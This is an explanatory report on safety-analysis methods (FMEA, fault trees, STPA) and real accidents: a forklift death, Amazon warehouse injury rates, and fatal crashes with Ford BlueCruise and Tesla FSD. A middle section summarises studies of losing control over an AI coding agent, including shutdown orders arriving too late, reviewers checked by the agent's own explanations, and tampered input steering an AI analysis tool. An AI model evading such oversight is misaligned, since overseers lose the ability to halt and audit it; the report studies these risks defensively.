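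Fault trees can represent a shared cause. The analyst can add "worker kneels in the blind spot" as a single event that feeds both branches. ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's recommended practice for safety assessment, includes a separate common-cause analysis in addition to fault trees. The analyst still has to think of the shared cause, and drawing the tree does little to suggest it.

Leveson and Thomas object more broadly that these probabilities only make sense for events that behave like random failures, and people and software don't behave that way. The figure of 0.2 for removals with the power on, for example, would depend on how often the alarms went off, how far behind the shift was and whether supervisors objected, and it could double in a busy week. An engineer might reply that a fault tree is useful even without numbers, because it identifies the smallest combinations of events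 that cause the accident. The tree above has three, one for each branch under the OR gate. All three include a restart with someone in reach, so preventing that would block them all, whatever the true probabilities are.

### STPA: the forklift as a control problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on a different model of why accidents happen, called STAMP. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed both. In STAMP, an accident occurs when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact dangerously.

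The analysis begins with the loss, a worker's death or injury, and the hazard, which is that the forklift or its forks move under power while somebody is within reach. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the forklift must not move while anyone is within reach.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Plant managers control the workers through procedures, training and spot checks, and learn about problems from reports of delays and injuries. Workers control the forklift with the emergency stop and the manual reset, and an alarm sounds when the forklift has stopped. The forklift's software controls the motors and forks, and its sensors detect whether the path is blocked.

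The diagram shows that workers had another way to command the forklift. If nobody had triggered the emergency stop, removing an obstacle made the forklift resume. The coordinator may have thought he was only tidying up a piece of plastic, but by removing it he restarted the forklift while he was under its forks.

The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, given when it is dangerous, given at the wrong moment, or stopped too soon or continued too long. For two of the forklift's commands, the answers might be:

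| Command | Missing | Given when dangerous | Wrong moment | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume (from the software) | Forklift blocks an aisle, causing delay | A person is under the forks | Before the worker has stepped clear | Forks keep descending after they meet resistance |
| Emergency stop (from the worker) | Worker reaches in with the power on | Forklift halts where another vehicle may hit it | After the forks have come down | A colleague resets the forklift while someone is under it |

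The last step is to trace why each unsafe command might occur. A controller acts on its process model, a stored picture of the process that can be wrong. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The forklift's software made a similar error when it recorded the path as clear because the plastic was gone. It had no information about the space under the forks, where the man was.

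The worker could also have misunderstood the danger. Perhaps he had cleared many strips without trouble, or assumed that a stationary forklift was safe. The recommendation to copy the manufacturer's requirements into company procedures suggests that the plant's instructions may have left them out, though the investigators did not say so. Managers may have heard about the strips only as a cause of delay.

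The forklift's second movement also counts as an unsafe command, because it drove off with an injured man slumped over it. The investigators did not explain why it had paused or why it started again. An STPA team would want to know both, because a fix that protected only people kneeling under the forks could leave this second problem in place.

STPA suggests remedies other than retraining. The manufacturer could require a manual reset after every obstacle stop, so that removing the plastic would no longer restart the forklift. However, workers would have to reset it for every strip, and someone who did that all day might begin to do it without looking. The manufacturer could also add a sensor under the forks, or make the forks stop when they meet resistance. Wrapping the pallets so that the plastic did not tear would remove most of the reasons to approach the forklift.

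Leveson and Thomas describe a similar analysis at an aircraft factory that was introducing automated ground vehicles, which workers drove by handheld control. Eight specialists and a facilitator spent three weeks and about 300 hours on it, and found several problems without needing an injury to investigate. The scanners could miss obstacles above the vehicle, and the motors would keep pushing at full force against anything the scanners missed. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed scanners that held up production, and the next person to use the vehicle would not know the scanners were off. The team proposed a warning light or sound for disabled scanners, and motors that could sense resistance.

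### Harm without a fault

At least on the day of the accident, the bottling plant's forklift was "unsafe but not unreliable", to use a phrase from an International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) slide deck, because it did what it was designed to do.

Carmakers have a standard for this kind of danger, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that occurs when a vehicle's equipment has no fault, and complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Under ISO 21448, designers look for limits in what a system can perceive or do, gaps in its specification, and misuse they could reasonably foresee. They also look for triggering conditions, such as low sun shining into a camera, that turn one of these weaknesses into dangerous behaviour. Testing should then reduce both the known dangerous situations and the ones nobody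 had thought of.

The standard applies to road vehicles, so it did not govern the forklift, but its categories fit the accident well. The sensors' field had a gap under the forks. Skipping the emergency stop was foreseeable misuse, given how often the strips set off the alarms. The triggering condition was a strip hanging inside the field while the person removing it was outside. A designer who followed this approach would have had to investigate further, even though the manual prohibited what the worker did.

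A weakness of ISO 21448 is that nobody can show that a search for unknown situations is complete, so designers need other ways to find them. VDA (2025), a guide from the German car industry's association, covers the standard alongside FMEA, fault trees and STPA. Using the standard with these methods seems right, since it gives designers a reason to look for harm that occurs without a fault, and STPA provides a procedure for doing so.

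### What the methods find and what they cost

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Studies by other researchers support only part of this claim.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students in Stuttgart use the three methods. Three groups of seven analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method each time. The researchers pooled all the safety requirements the groups found and calculated the average share of them found with each method.

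| Method | Share of requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but was the slowest, which contradicts the claim about cost. It still found slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA. The sessions lasted two hours, and the STPA groups might have found more with more time. A bigger limitation is that the shares are percentages of the requirements the students found between them, and nobody knows which requirements no group found. Most of the students also had little experience of safety analysis, and professionals with 20 years of FMEA experience might produce a different ranking.

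Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, got much closer results for a car's automatic braking system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common. STPA missed eight of the hazards that FMEA found, so it does not always find everything that the older methods do. It did give more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. But a different researcher carried out each analysis, so some of the differences may reflect the researchers rather than the methods.

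Sulaman and colleagues also note that STPA has no step for ranking hazards by severity. This is a drawback for a plant manager with a long list of hazards and a small budget. STPA's users can answer that a bad ranking is worse than none, and the torn-wrapping example gives them some support, but the manager still has to decide which hazards to address first. Another complaint is that the last step, tracing causes, is hard. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds with a more formal procedure, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps.

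The evidence supports using more than one method. For the forklift, STPA seems the best way to discover that removing plastic could start the machine. An FMEA would be better for checking the parts that might wear out, and a fault tree could then show which fix blocks the most routes to a death.

### STPA and AI systems

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI systems, whose components are often language models that can't be inspected for wear. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried it on a published safety argument for controlling an AI system and concluded that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in an AI system's control loop works properly, as happened with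 the forklift.

The most detailed of these studies is about an AI coding agent that a developer uses inside its own company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against fault trees and FMEA because both focus on failures of individual parts. Fault trees also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control might not have.

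Their control structure has a safety team at the top, then a software engineer, then the agent, with the company's code at the bottom. One unsafe command is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done damage. The safety team might see the problem but have to wait for a decision procedure, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. The colleague's emergency stop at the bottling plant was unsafe in the same way, because it worked but came too late.

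Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. They used one to check published plans for gaps, and found that the developers' safety frameworks name someone who can expand an AI system's use but nobody who can cut it back. They used the other to examine how ordinary work weakens safeguards. For example, reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code may check only that the two match, instead of judging the code independently.

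*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it identified include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. This is also relevant to the research by Carlucci and colleagues, who used language models to suggest candidate causes and warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

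Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They worked from public documents about a generic company, so they cannot say whether any of the hazards exist at a real one. They declined to rank their findings because, without data on how often things go wrong, a ranking would look more precise than it was. A developer could do better with its own records of incidents, delayed alerts and exceptions to its rules, just as the bottling company could have counted how often its workers cleared plastic with the power on.

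## Injury rates in Amazon's robotic warehouses

The robot at AJIN and the forklift at the bottling plant crushed people. Robots can also injure workers without touching them, by changing the work left for people to do. Much of the evidence comes from Amazon. The company has more than a million warehouse robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Most of the robots carry shelves of goods to workers.

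### How the robots change the job

A fulfilment centre is a warehouse where workers store goods and assemble customers' orders. In a traditional centre, workers walk to the shelves, often covering 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete, according to Anway's article on the labour-law site OnLabor. In a robotic centre, they stand at a station and robots bring the shelves to them. This removes most of the walking, but also the break it gave workers from lifting and reaching.

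Workers who don't walk can handle many more items, and Anway reports that targets rose from about 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400. Candace Dixon, who loaded products onto the robots' shelves, had to scan and place an item every 11 seconds, squatting to lift heavy items and climbing a stepladder to reach the top. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs and chronic pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to the job.

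The robots make this pace possible, but managers decide how fast people must work. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021), a report by a coalition of labour unions, describes a timer that starts whenever a worker picks or stows an item. If the next item takes too long, the system logs the gap as "time off task", and managers can discipline or fire workers who fall behind. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), which draws on two years of ethnographic research with Amazon's warehouse workers, describes cameras, scanners and sensors that measure their productivity.

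### Fewer severe injuries, more of the others

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) examined whether robots make warehouse work safer by comparing injury records from robotic and traditional Amazon fulfilment centres. The annual records covered 141 centres between 2016 and 2020.

The study counted an injury as severe if the employee missed days of work because of it, as might happen after a broken bone or a bad fall. All other injuries were non-severe, including many sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems. Because the labels depend on missed work rather than pain or lasting damage, a back injury like Dixon's could count as non-severe if the employer moved the worker straight to lighter duties.

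Robotic centres had a 40% lower rate of severe injuries than traditional centres and a 77% higher rate of non-severe injuries. With these changes, the total injury rate falls only if severe injuries start out more than about 1.9 times as common as non-severe ones. For example, if a traditional centre had four severe and two non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year, the rates would change to 2.4 and 3.5, and the total would stay at about six. If it had three of each, the total would rise from 6 to 7.1.

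To test whether pace was responsible, Burtch and colleagues looked at busy periods such as Black Friday and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. All kinds of injuries may rise during these periods because more people are working longer hours. The researchers therefore compared sprains and strains with cuts, fractures and bruises, which have less to do with repetition. They checked whether the gap between the two groups widened more at robotic centres than at traditional ones during these periods.

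In an invented example, strains at a robotic centre rise from 10 to 16 a week during a sale, while cuts and bruises rise from 10 to 12. Strains therefore rise by four more than cuts and bruises. At a traditional centre, strains rise from 10 to 13 and cuts and bruises from 10 to 12, a difference of one. The method attributes the gap between four and one, or three extra strains a week, to the combination of robots and a heavy workload.

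The researchers found a relative increase in sprains and strains at robotic centres in busy periods, and concluded that the faster pace explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries. That seems a fair reading, but temporary staff could also account for some of the increase, because new workers may strain themselves more easily and robotic centres might hire more of them for the holidays.

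Burtch and colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, an article from Greenwood's employer, George Mason University, reports that people at robotic centres described the work as "not physically exhausting" and better than at the older sites. They also described targets that were two to three times higher in some cases, and work so repetitive that some burned out and others "zoned out". People who post about their jobs aren't a random sample of the workforce, but their accounts fit the injury figures.

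A more serious complication is that, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon introduced a "temporary light duty" programme for injured workers during the study period. The rate of light-duty cases more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. If robotic centres found lighter work for injured people more readily than traditional ones did, the same back strain would count as non-severe at a robotic centre and severe at a traditional one. That could explain some of the fall in severe injuries and some of the rise in non-severe ones, even if the injuries themselves were no different. It would not so easily explain why strains in particular increased during sales.

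### Why other comparisons disagree

Several other comparisons of Amazon's sites have produced conflicting results. The investigative publication Reveal obtained Amazon's internal records, and Engadget reported Reveal's results. Amazon has published its own claim, based on company data.

| Source | Years | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Missed work | 40% lower |
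| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | No missed work | 77% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | Missed work or light duty | 55% higher (7.9 against 5.1 per 100 workers) |
| Reveal, via Engadget | 2016–2019 | "Serious" injuries | 50% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable injuries; missed work | Both lower, no figures given |

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since the union coalition's "serious" injuries include light-duty cases, which Burtch and colleagues count as non-severe. But this can't explain the whole gap. A 40% fall in lost-time cases and a 77% rise in light-duty cases would add up to a 55% increase only if light-duty cases started out more than four times as common as lost-time cases. In 2019, Amazon had nearly twice as many lost-time cases as light-duty cases.

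The rest probably comes from comparing different kinds of sites. Suppose a company puts robots mainly into its busiest warehouses, and that they cut injuries by a quarter wherever they go. At busy sites the rate falls from 8 to 6 per 100 workers, and at quiet sites from 4 to 3. Now suppose 90% of the workers at robotic sites are in busy warehouses, but only 10% of those at traditional sites. The averages are:

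Robotic sites: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7

Traditional sites: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4

The robotic sites look 30% more dangerous, even though robots made every warehouse safer. An adjusted estimate avoids this error by comparing similarly busy sites.

Adjustment can also hide harm caused by robots. If a warehouse is busier because it has robots, the faster pace is one of their effects, and a comparison that holds pace constant leaves out the injuries that pace causes. An analyst should adjust for differences that existed before the robots arrived, such as a site's size or what it ships, but not for the workload that followed.

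The union coalition compared only warehouses that ship small and medium-sized items, which makes the sites more alike, but it did not adjust for their other differences. Following one warehouse over time avoids comparing different sites. Anway cites Reveal's finding that the serious injury rate at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. But other things can change in four years, including how many orders a warehouse handles and how quickly it has to ship them.

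Amazon's claim is the hardest to assess because the company gave no numbers or list of the sites involved. If its "non-robotics sites" included delivery stations, where the coalition found higher injury rates than in fulfilment centres, the robotic sites would look safer for reasons unrelated to robots. Burtch and colleagues' results support the claim about lost-time injuries, but fit less well with the claim about all recordable injuries (roughly, those needing more than first aid). By 2022, Amazon's other recordable cases in the US outnumbered lost-time cases by about three to one. Applying the study's percentages to that mix would give a higher total of recordable injuries at robotic sites.

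The estimates by Burtch and colleagues are better evidence of how robots affect injuries than the raw gaps in injury rates between warehouses with and without robots. They do not come from an experiment, though, because Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses would get robots. Someone deciding which warehouse to work in might reasonably care more about the raw rate.

### Injury figures since 2020

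The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) puts Amazon's US injury rate at 6.0 per 100 full-time workers in 2024, only 10% below the 2020 rate of 6.6. Amazon had promised in 2021 to halve its rate by 2025. According to InternetUA, however, Amazon says that since 2019 its recordable injury rate has fallen by 43% worldwide and its lost-time rate by 70%.

The starting year explains much of the difference, because the injury rate was unusually low in 2020. The coalition's own counts imply that the rate was about 8.8 in 2019 and has fallen by roughly a third since then. They also show that the lost-time rate fell by about three quarters, from 5.0 to 1.2, which is close to the drop Amazon reports.

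Over the same five years, however, the light-duty rate rose from 2.7 to 4.5. If all of that increase came from injured workers who would previously have stayed at home, it would account for nearly half of the fall in lost-time injuries. The Nation (2024) criticised an Amazon safety report for highlighting the lost-time rate and leaving out light duty. An Amazon representative replied that the reporting categories are "subjective".

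Light duty can also last a long time. Amazon's workers spent almost 1.7 million days on restricted or transferred duties in 2024, or about 46 days for every injury that led to light duty or missed work. A safety manager who tracked only the lost-time rate would miss most of this light duty.

Injuries still cluster around Amazon's big sales. In 2024, the company recorded 770 serious injuries in the week before Prime Day week and 1,032 in Prime Day week. The year's highest weekly figure, 1,043, came around Cyber Monday. These are counts, not rates, so some of the increase must reflect extra hours worked.

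Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. The coalition did not separate robotic sites from the rest in its 2024 figures, as it had before, so they can't show whether the pattern Burtch and colleagues found has lasted. Amazon dismisses its critics' findings as outdated, and the comparisons between robotic and other sites do stop at 2020. OSHA publishes each site's injury totals, so anyone with a current list of robotic warehouses could repeat those comparisons.

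### Slowing the work

The best evidence that a slower pace prevents injuries comes from the pandemic. In March 2020, Amazon stopped disciplining warehouse workers for missing productivity targets. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon's warehouse injury rate fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020, when the rate at robotic sites was 14% higher than at other sites, a smaller gap than before. Amazon brought back revised targets that October. *The Injury Machine*, a later report by the center, found that the injury rate across Amazon's facilities rose by 20% in 2021.

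The pandemic changed much else in warehouses, so the timing alone is weak evidence. But an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria examined two temporary policies, the pause in discipline and more time off, and found that both lowered the risk of injury, according to ABC News. The study team asked Amazon to make the policies permanent, but company leaders refused, saying this might "negatively impact" productivity.

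These details became public through the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. It describes Soteria as Amazon's first causal analysis of warehouse injuries and says a separate internal team later reviewed the findings and blamed injuries on workers' "frailty". Amazon accused the committee of twisting information to support a false narrative, but the company could have done more to correct the record, since it had supplied only 285 documents in 18 months.

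A second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a worker picking items from shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. At 300 items an hour and one movement per item, a picker would pass that limit after about six and a half hours. Amazon never adopted the limit as a rule. The company says a pilot showed that the team's proposed intervention was "ineffective", according to Carrier Management (2024). Even if that intervention failed, its failure would not show that the limit was wrong.

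Some US states now regulate warehouse quotas. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and bans quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws. In 2024, California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and denied having fixed quotas, but the Senate report says the company sets required hourly rates.

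The California law does not set a maximum speed, so a worker could take every break, know the exact target and still make far more than 1,940 movements in a shift. National injury figures can't show whether such laws help, because they combine states with and without them.

Rest and job rotation are less direct remedies. According to the Senate report, Amazon kept using "microbreaks" after finding that they had no effect on musculoskeletal disorders. That finding casts doubt on very short pauses, but not on longer ones. George Mason University recommends rotating workers between tasks and setting realistic goals. Rotation should help if the next task uses different muscles, but moving someone from picking to stowing might not, since both involve lifting and reaching all day.

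Amazon has put more emphasis on workstation design. It says its Sequoia system delivers containers between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, where lifting takes the least effort, so workers squat and reach overhead less often. A newer robot, Vulcan, handles items on the highest and lowest shelves. Both would have spared Dixon some of the squatting and climbing. But workers could lose the benefit if managers raise targets because items are easier to reach. Amazon could test whether the new stations reduce injuries by installing them at some warehouses before others, keeping targets the same, and publishing figures for both light-duty and lost-time injuries.

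## Fatal crashes in cars with driver assistance: Ford and Tesla

Level 2 driver assistance also changes the driver's main job to watching the car. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E drivers who were not watching ran into stationary cars at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Both were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways.

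The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. It examined the two crashes together in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

### Two crashes in eight days

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
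| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| State of the Ford driver | Sober, looking mostly at the centre screen | Drunk, probably looking at a phone |
| Braking by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. A Honda SUV had stopped ahead in the centre lane. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Another motorist had reached the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time. The Honda's driver, who died, had about four times the legal alcohol limit for driving in Texas. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped.

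In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing in the road and the Elantra driver was getting out when the Ford hit the Elantra, and both of them died. The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal threshold of 0.08. Because the road curved, the Elantra was visible for about five seconds at the Ford's speed, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead, which swerved around the stopped vehicles and crashed, may have shortened that time.

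### Why neither car braked

BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front. Ford programmed this cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, because the sensors can confuse a distant stopped car with a sign or a bridge support, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. But BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so a driver could have both hands off the wheel at speeds where the cruise control would not slow down for a stopped vehicle. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

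Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, had no such cut-off, but it acted only when the camera and radar strongly agreed. Ford's software rated its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5 and required a 5 to brake. In Philadelphia, the sensors picked up the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 metres away, and the confidence score was 0. The software requested a warning for the driver only in the last 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio car kept no record of what its sensors detected, but its airbag computer showed that emergency braking was switched on and never activated.

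Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to respond to a stationary car at night and motorway speed. The official tests could not have alerted buyers to this, because when Ford built these cars, the US government's test of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle went no faster than 25 mph. The car did well in that test.

From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, including at night. Above that speed, the brakes need only activate, but this could still greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. The NTSB calculated that if a car traveling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph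 and under 1% at 39 mph.

### How the driver-monitoring camera failed

The Mach-E has a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's head and eyes. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the instruments and the centre screen, and treats the driver as watching the road only when they look at the windscreen. If they look anywhere else for five seconds, the car gives a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more insistent, and eventually the car brakes to a crawl or a stop.

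The weakness was in how the timer reset. A glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds set it back to zero. The camera's record of the last five seconds in San Antonio shows the effect:

| Where the driver looked | Duration | Timer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 |
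| Road | 0.2 seconds | 0 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, but the software rated the driver as attentive throughout, and the timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. Under the same rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2 seconds without ever triggering an alert. That driver would be watching the road about 4% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel more than 160 metres during each look away.

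The system did detect longer lapses. It alerted the San Antonio driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the later alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in clear view. But a brief glance was enough to silence the alert, and probably too short for the driver to realize that the Honda wasn't moving.

Euro NCAP, which tests new cars for European consumers, has stricter requirements for its top safety ratings. The car must warn drivers when they look away for three seconds, and when short glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The rule on short glances might have produced another warning in San Antonio, but that depends on whether the driver looked at the road for two seconds between the recorded lapses, which nobody knows.

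In the Philadelphia crash, the camera had a different blind spot. It points up at the driver's face from below, so it cannot record anything held between the wheel and the windscreen. It recorded the driver looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and the software rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

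Investigators tested this explanation in a parked Mach-E, with a driver sitting in the same position. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel, the software correctly recorded that he wasn't looking at the road. When he looked at a phone held there, either upright or sideways, the software recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. The test shows that the driver in Philadelphia could have used a phone without an alert, but it doesn't prove that she did, and the NTSB never got access to her phone.

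### What watching does to attention

Engineers had good reason to expect this kind of inattention because psychologists had studied it for decades. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, whether high or low, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They seem to have decided that they could stop checking the automation when it was predictable.

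The same researchers found that people easily caught the failures when watching the gauges was their only task, but had trouble when another task also needed their attention. A driver following directions to a charger has such a task, and a car that steers itself gives the driver more time for it.

People are also bad at noticing things they don't expect. In laboratory tests with brief clips of road scenes, participants reached 80% accuracy after less than half a second when half of the clips contained a hazard. When only 1% of clips contained one, participants missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. A stopped car on a quiet motorway at night is more like the rare hazards than the frequent ones.

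Looking away from the road also slows drivers' responses after they look back. Horrey and Wickens tested this in a simulator where a hazard appeared only once the driver's eyes had returned to the road. After glances away of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. They were driving manually, so automation can't explain the slower responses.

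Keeping a driver's eyes on the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for about half an hour, then put a stationary object in their path that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one of them hit the object even though they were looking at it. They appear to have expected the car to avoid it. A camera that tracks only gaze direction could not detect this problem.

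Surveys suggest that many owners have similar expectations on public roads. In research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a body funded by car insurers, between 12% and 52% of owners were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable with this also did more things other than driving while at the wheel. Because all of these systems legally require the same supervision, such a large difference between manufacturers suggests that carelessness alone does not explain why owners treat them this way.

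### Driver or design

The case for blaming the driver is strongest in the Philadelphia crash. The driver was drunk, was driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone and was probably using a phone, any of which would be dangerous in an ordinary car. The San Antonio driver had owned his Ford since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and had just received two alerts. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had an adequate opportunity to see the hazard and try to avoid it.

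The case against the design is that it removed a prompt for distracted drivers to look up, and that Ford could have predicted the problem. In an ordinary car, someone who spends four-fifths of the time looking at a screen soon drifts out of lane and has to look up. BlueCruise kept the car centred, and the alert timer that replaced this prompt was much easier to satisfy. Every earlier NTSB investigation of a Level 2 crash had found inattention caused by overreliance, so poor supervision was foreseeable misuse, like skipping the emergency stop on the bottling plant's forklift.

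There is only poor evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes, a benefit that might justify some inattention. The IIHS found that cars with these systems had crash rates no lower than those of similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. But the study covered older Nissans and BMWs, so it is weak evidence about newer hands-free systems.

The NTSB listed the drivers' failings first in its statements of probable cause. It attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise, and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, as well as distraction and misuse of the system. It said the San Antonio car's inability to detect the Honda contributed to that crash. In the Philadelphia case, it also blamed Ford for not tying BlueCruise to the car's speed-limit function, which drivers could leave off or set to allow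 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB criticised the driver monitoring in its findings but did not name it as a cause of either crash.

Ford told investigators that, like the rest of the industry, it had balanced the risk of missing a hazard against the risk of braking unnecessarily. Investigators found no mechanical defect in either car, and both the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals. Ford had also confined hands-free driving to mapped motorways, which the NTSB praised. None of this answers the criticism of the timer, which worked as Ford intended.

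Even when drivers deserve most of the blame, the most useful fix can be a change to the car's design. Manuals have long told drivers to watch the road, with limited success, but Ford can change the timer in every car it builds. The NTSB asked Ford to make new cars warn about repeated short glances and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also wants BlueCruise to work only when emergency braking is on, and to limit speeding more tightly. These recommendations cover only new vehicles, so they would not change the monitoring in cars already on the road.

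In its other recommendations, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and asked the Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, to issue guidelines for designing such systems. Since July 2026, the European Union has required distraction warnings in every new car.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require cars to record how their driver assistance was working and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. Without Ford's help, police could not establish whether BlueCruise had been on. The proposed requirements would also help companies comply with federal crash-reporting rules.

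### The crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house. The car killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police he had switched on the car's self-driving software. Tesla calls this software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, but it is a Level 2 system.

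In *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, investigators confirmed the driver's statement that he had engaged FSD. But he left out that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as the car's data showed. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

Some later reporting instead claimed more about the driver's role than the NTSB had. The headline on Condon's article stated that a human had been steering the car, but the NTSB mentioned only the accelerator. It has not explained why the driver pressed the pedal or what FSD was doing just beforehand, and it has not yet determined the probable cause. The driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake or reacted to something the software did, and those explanations would call for different remedies.

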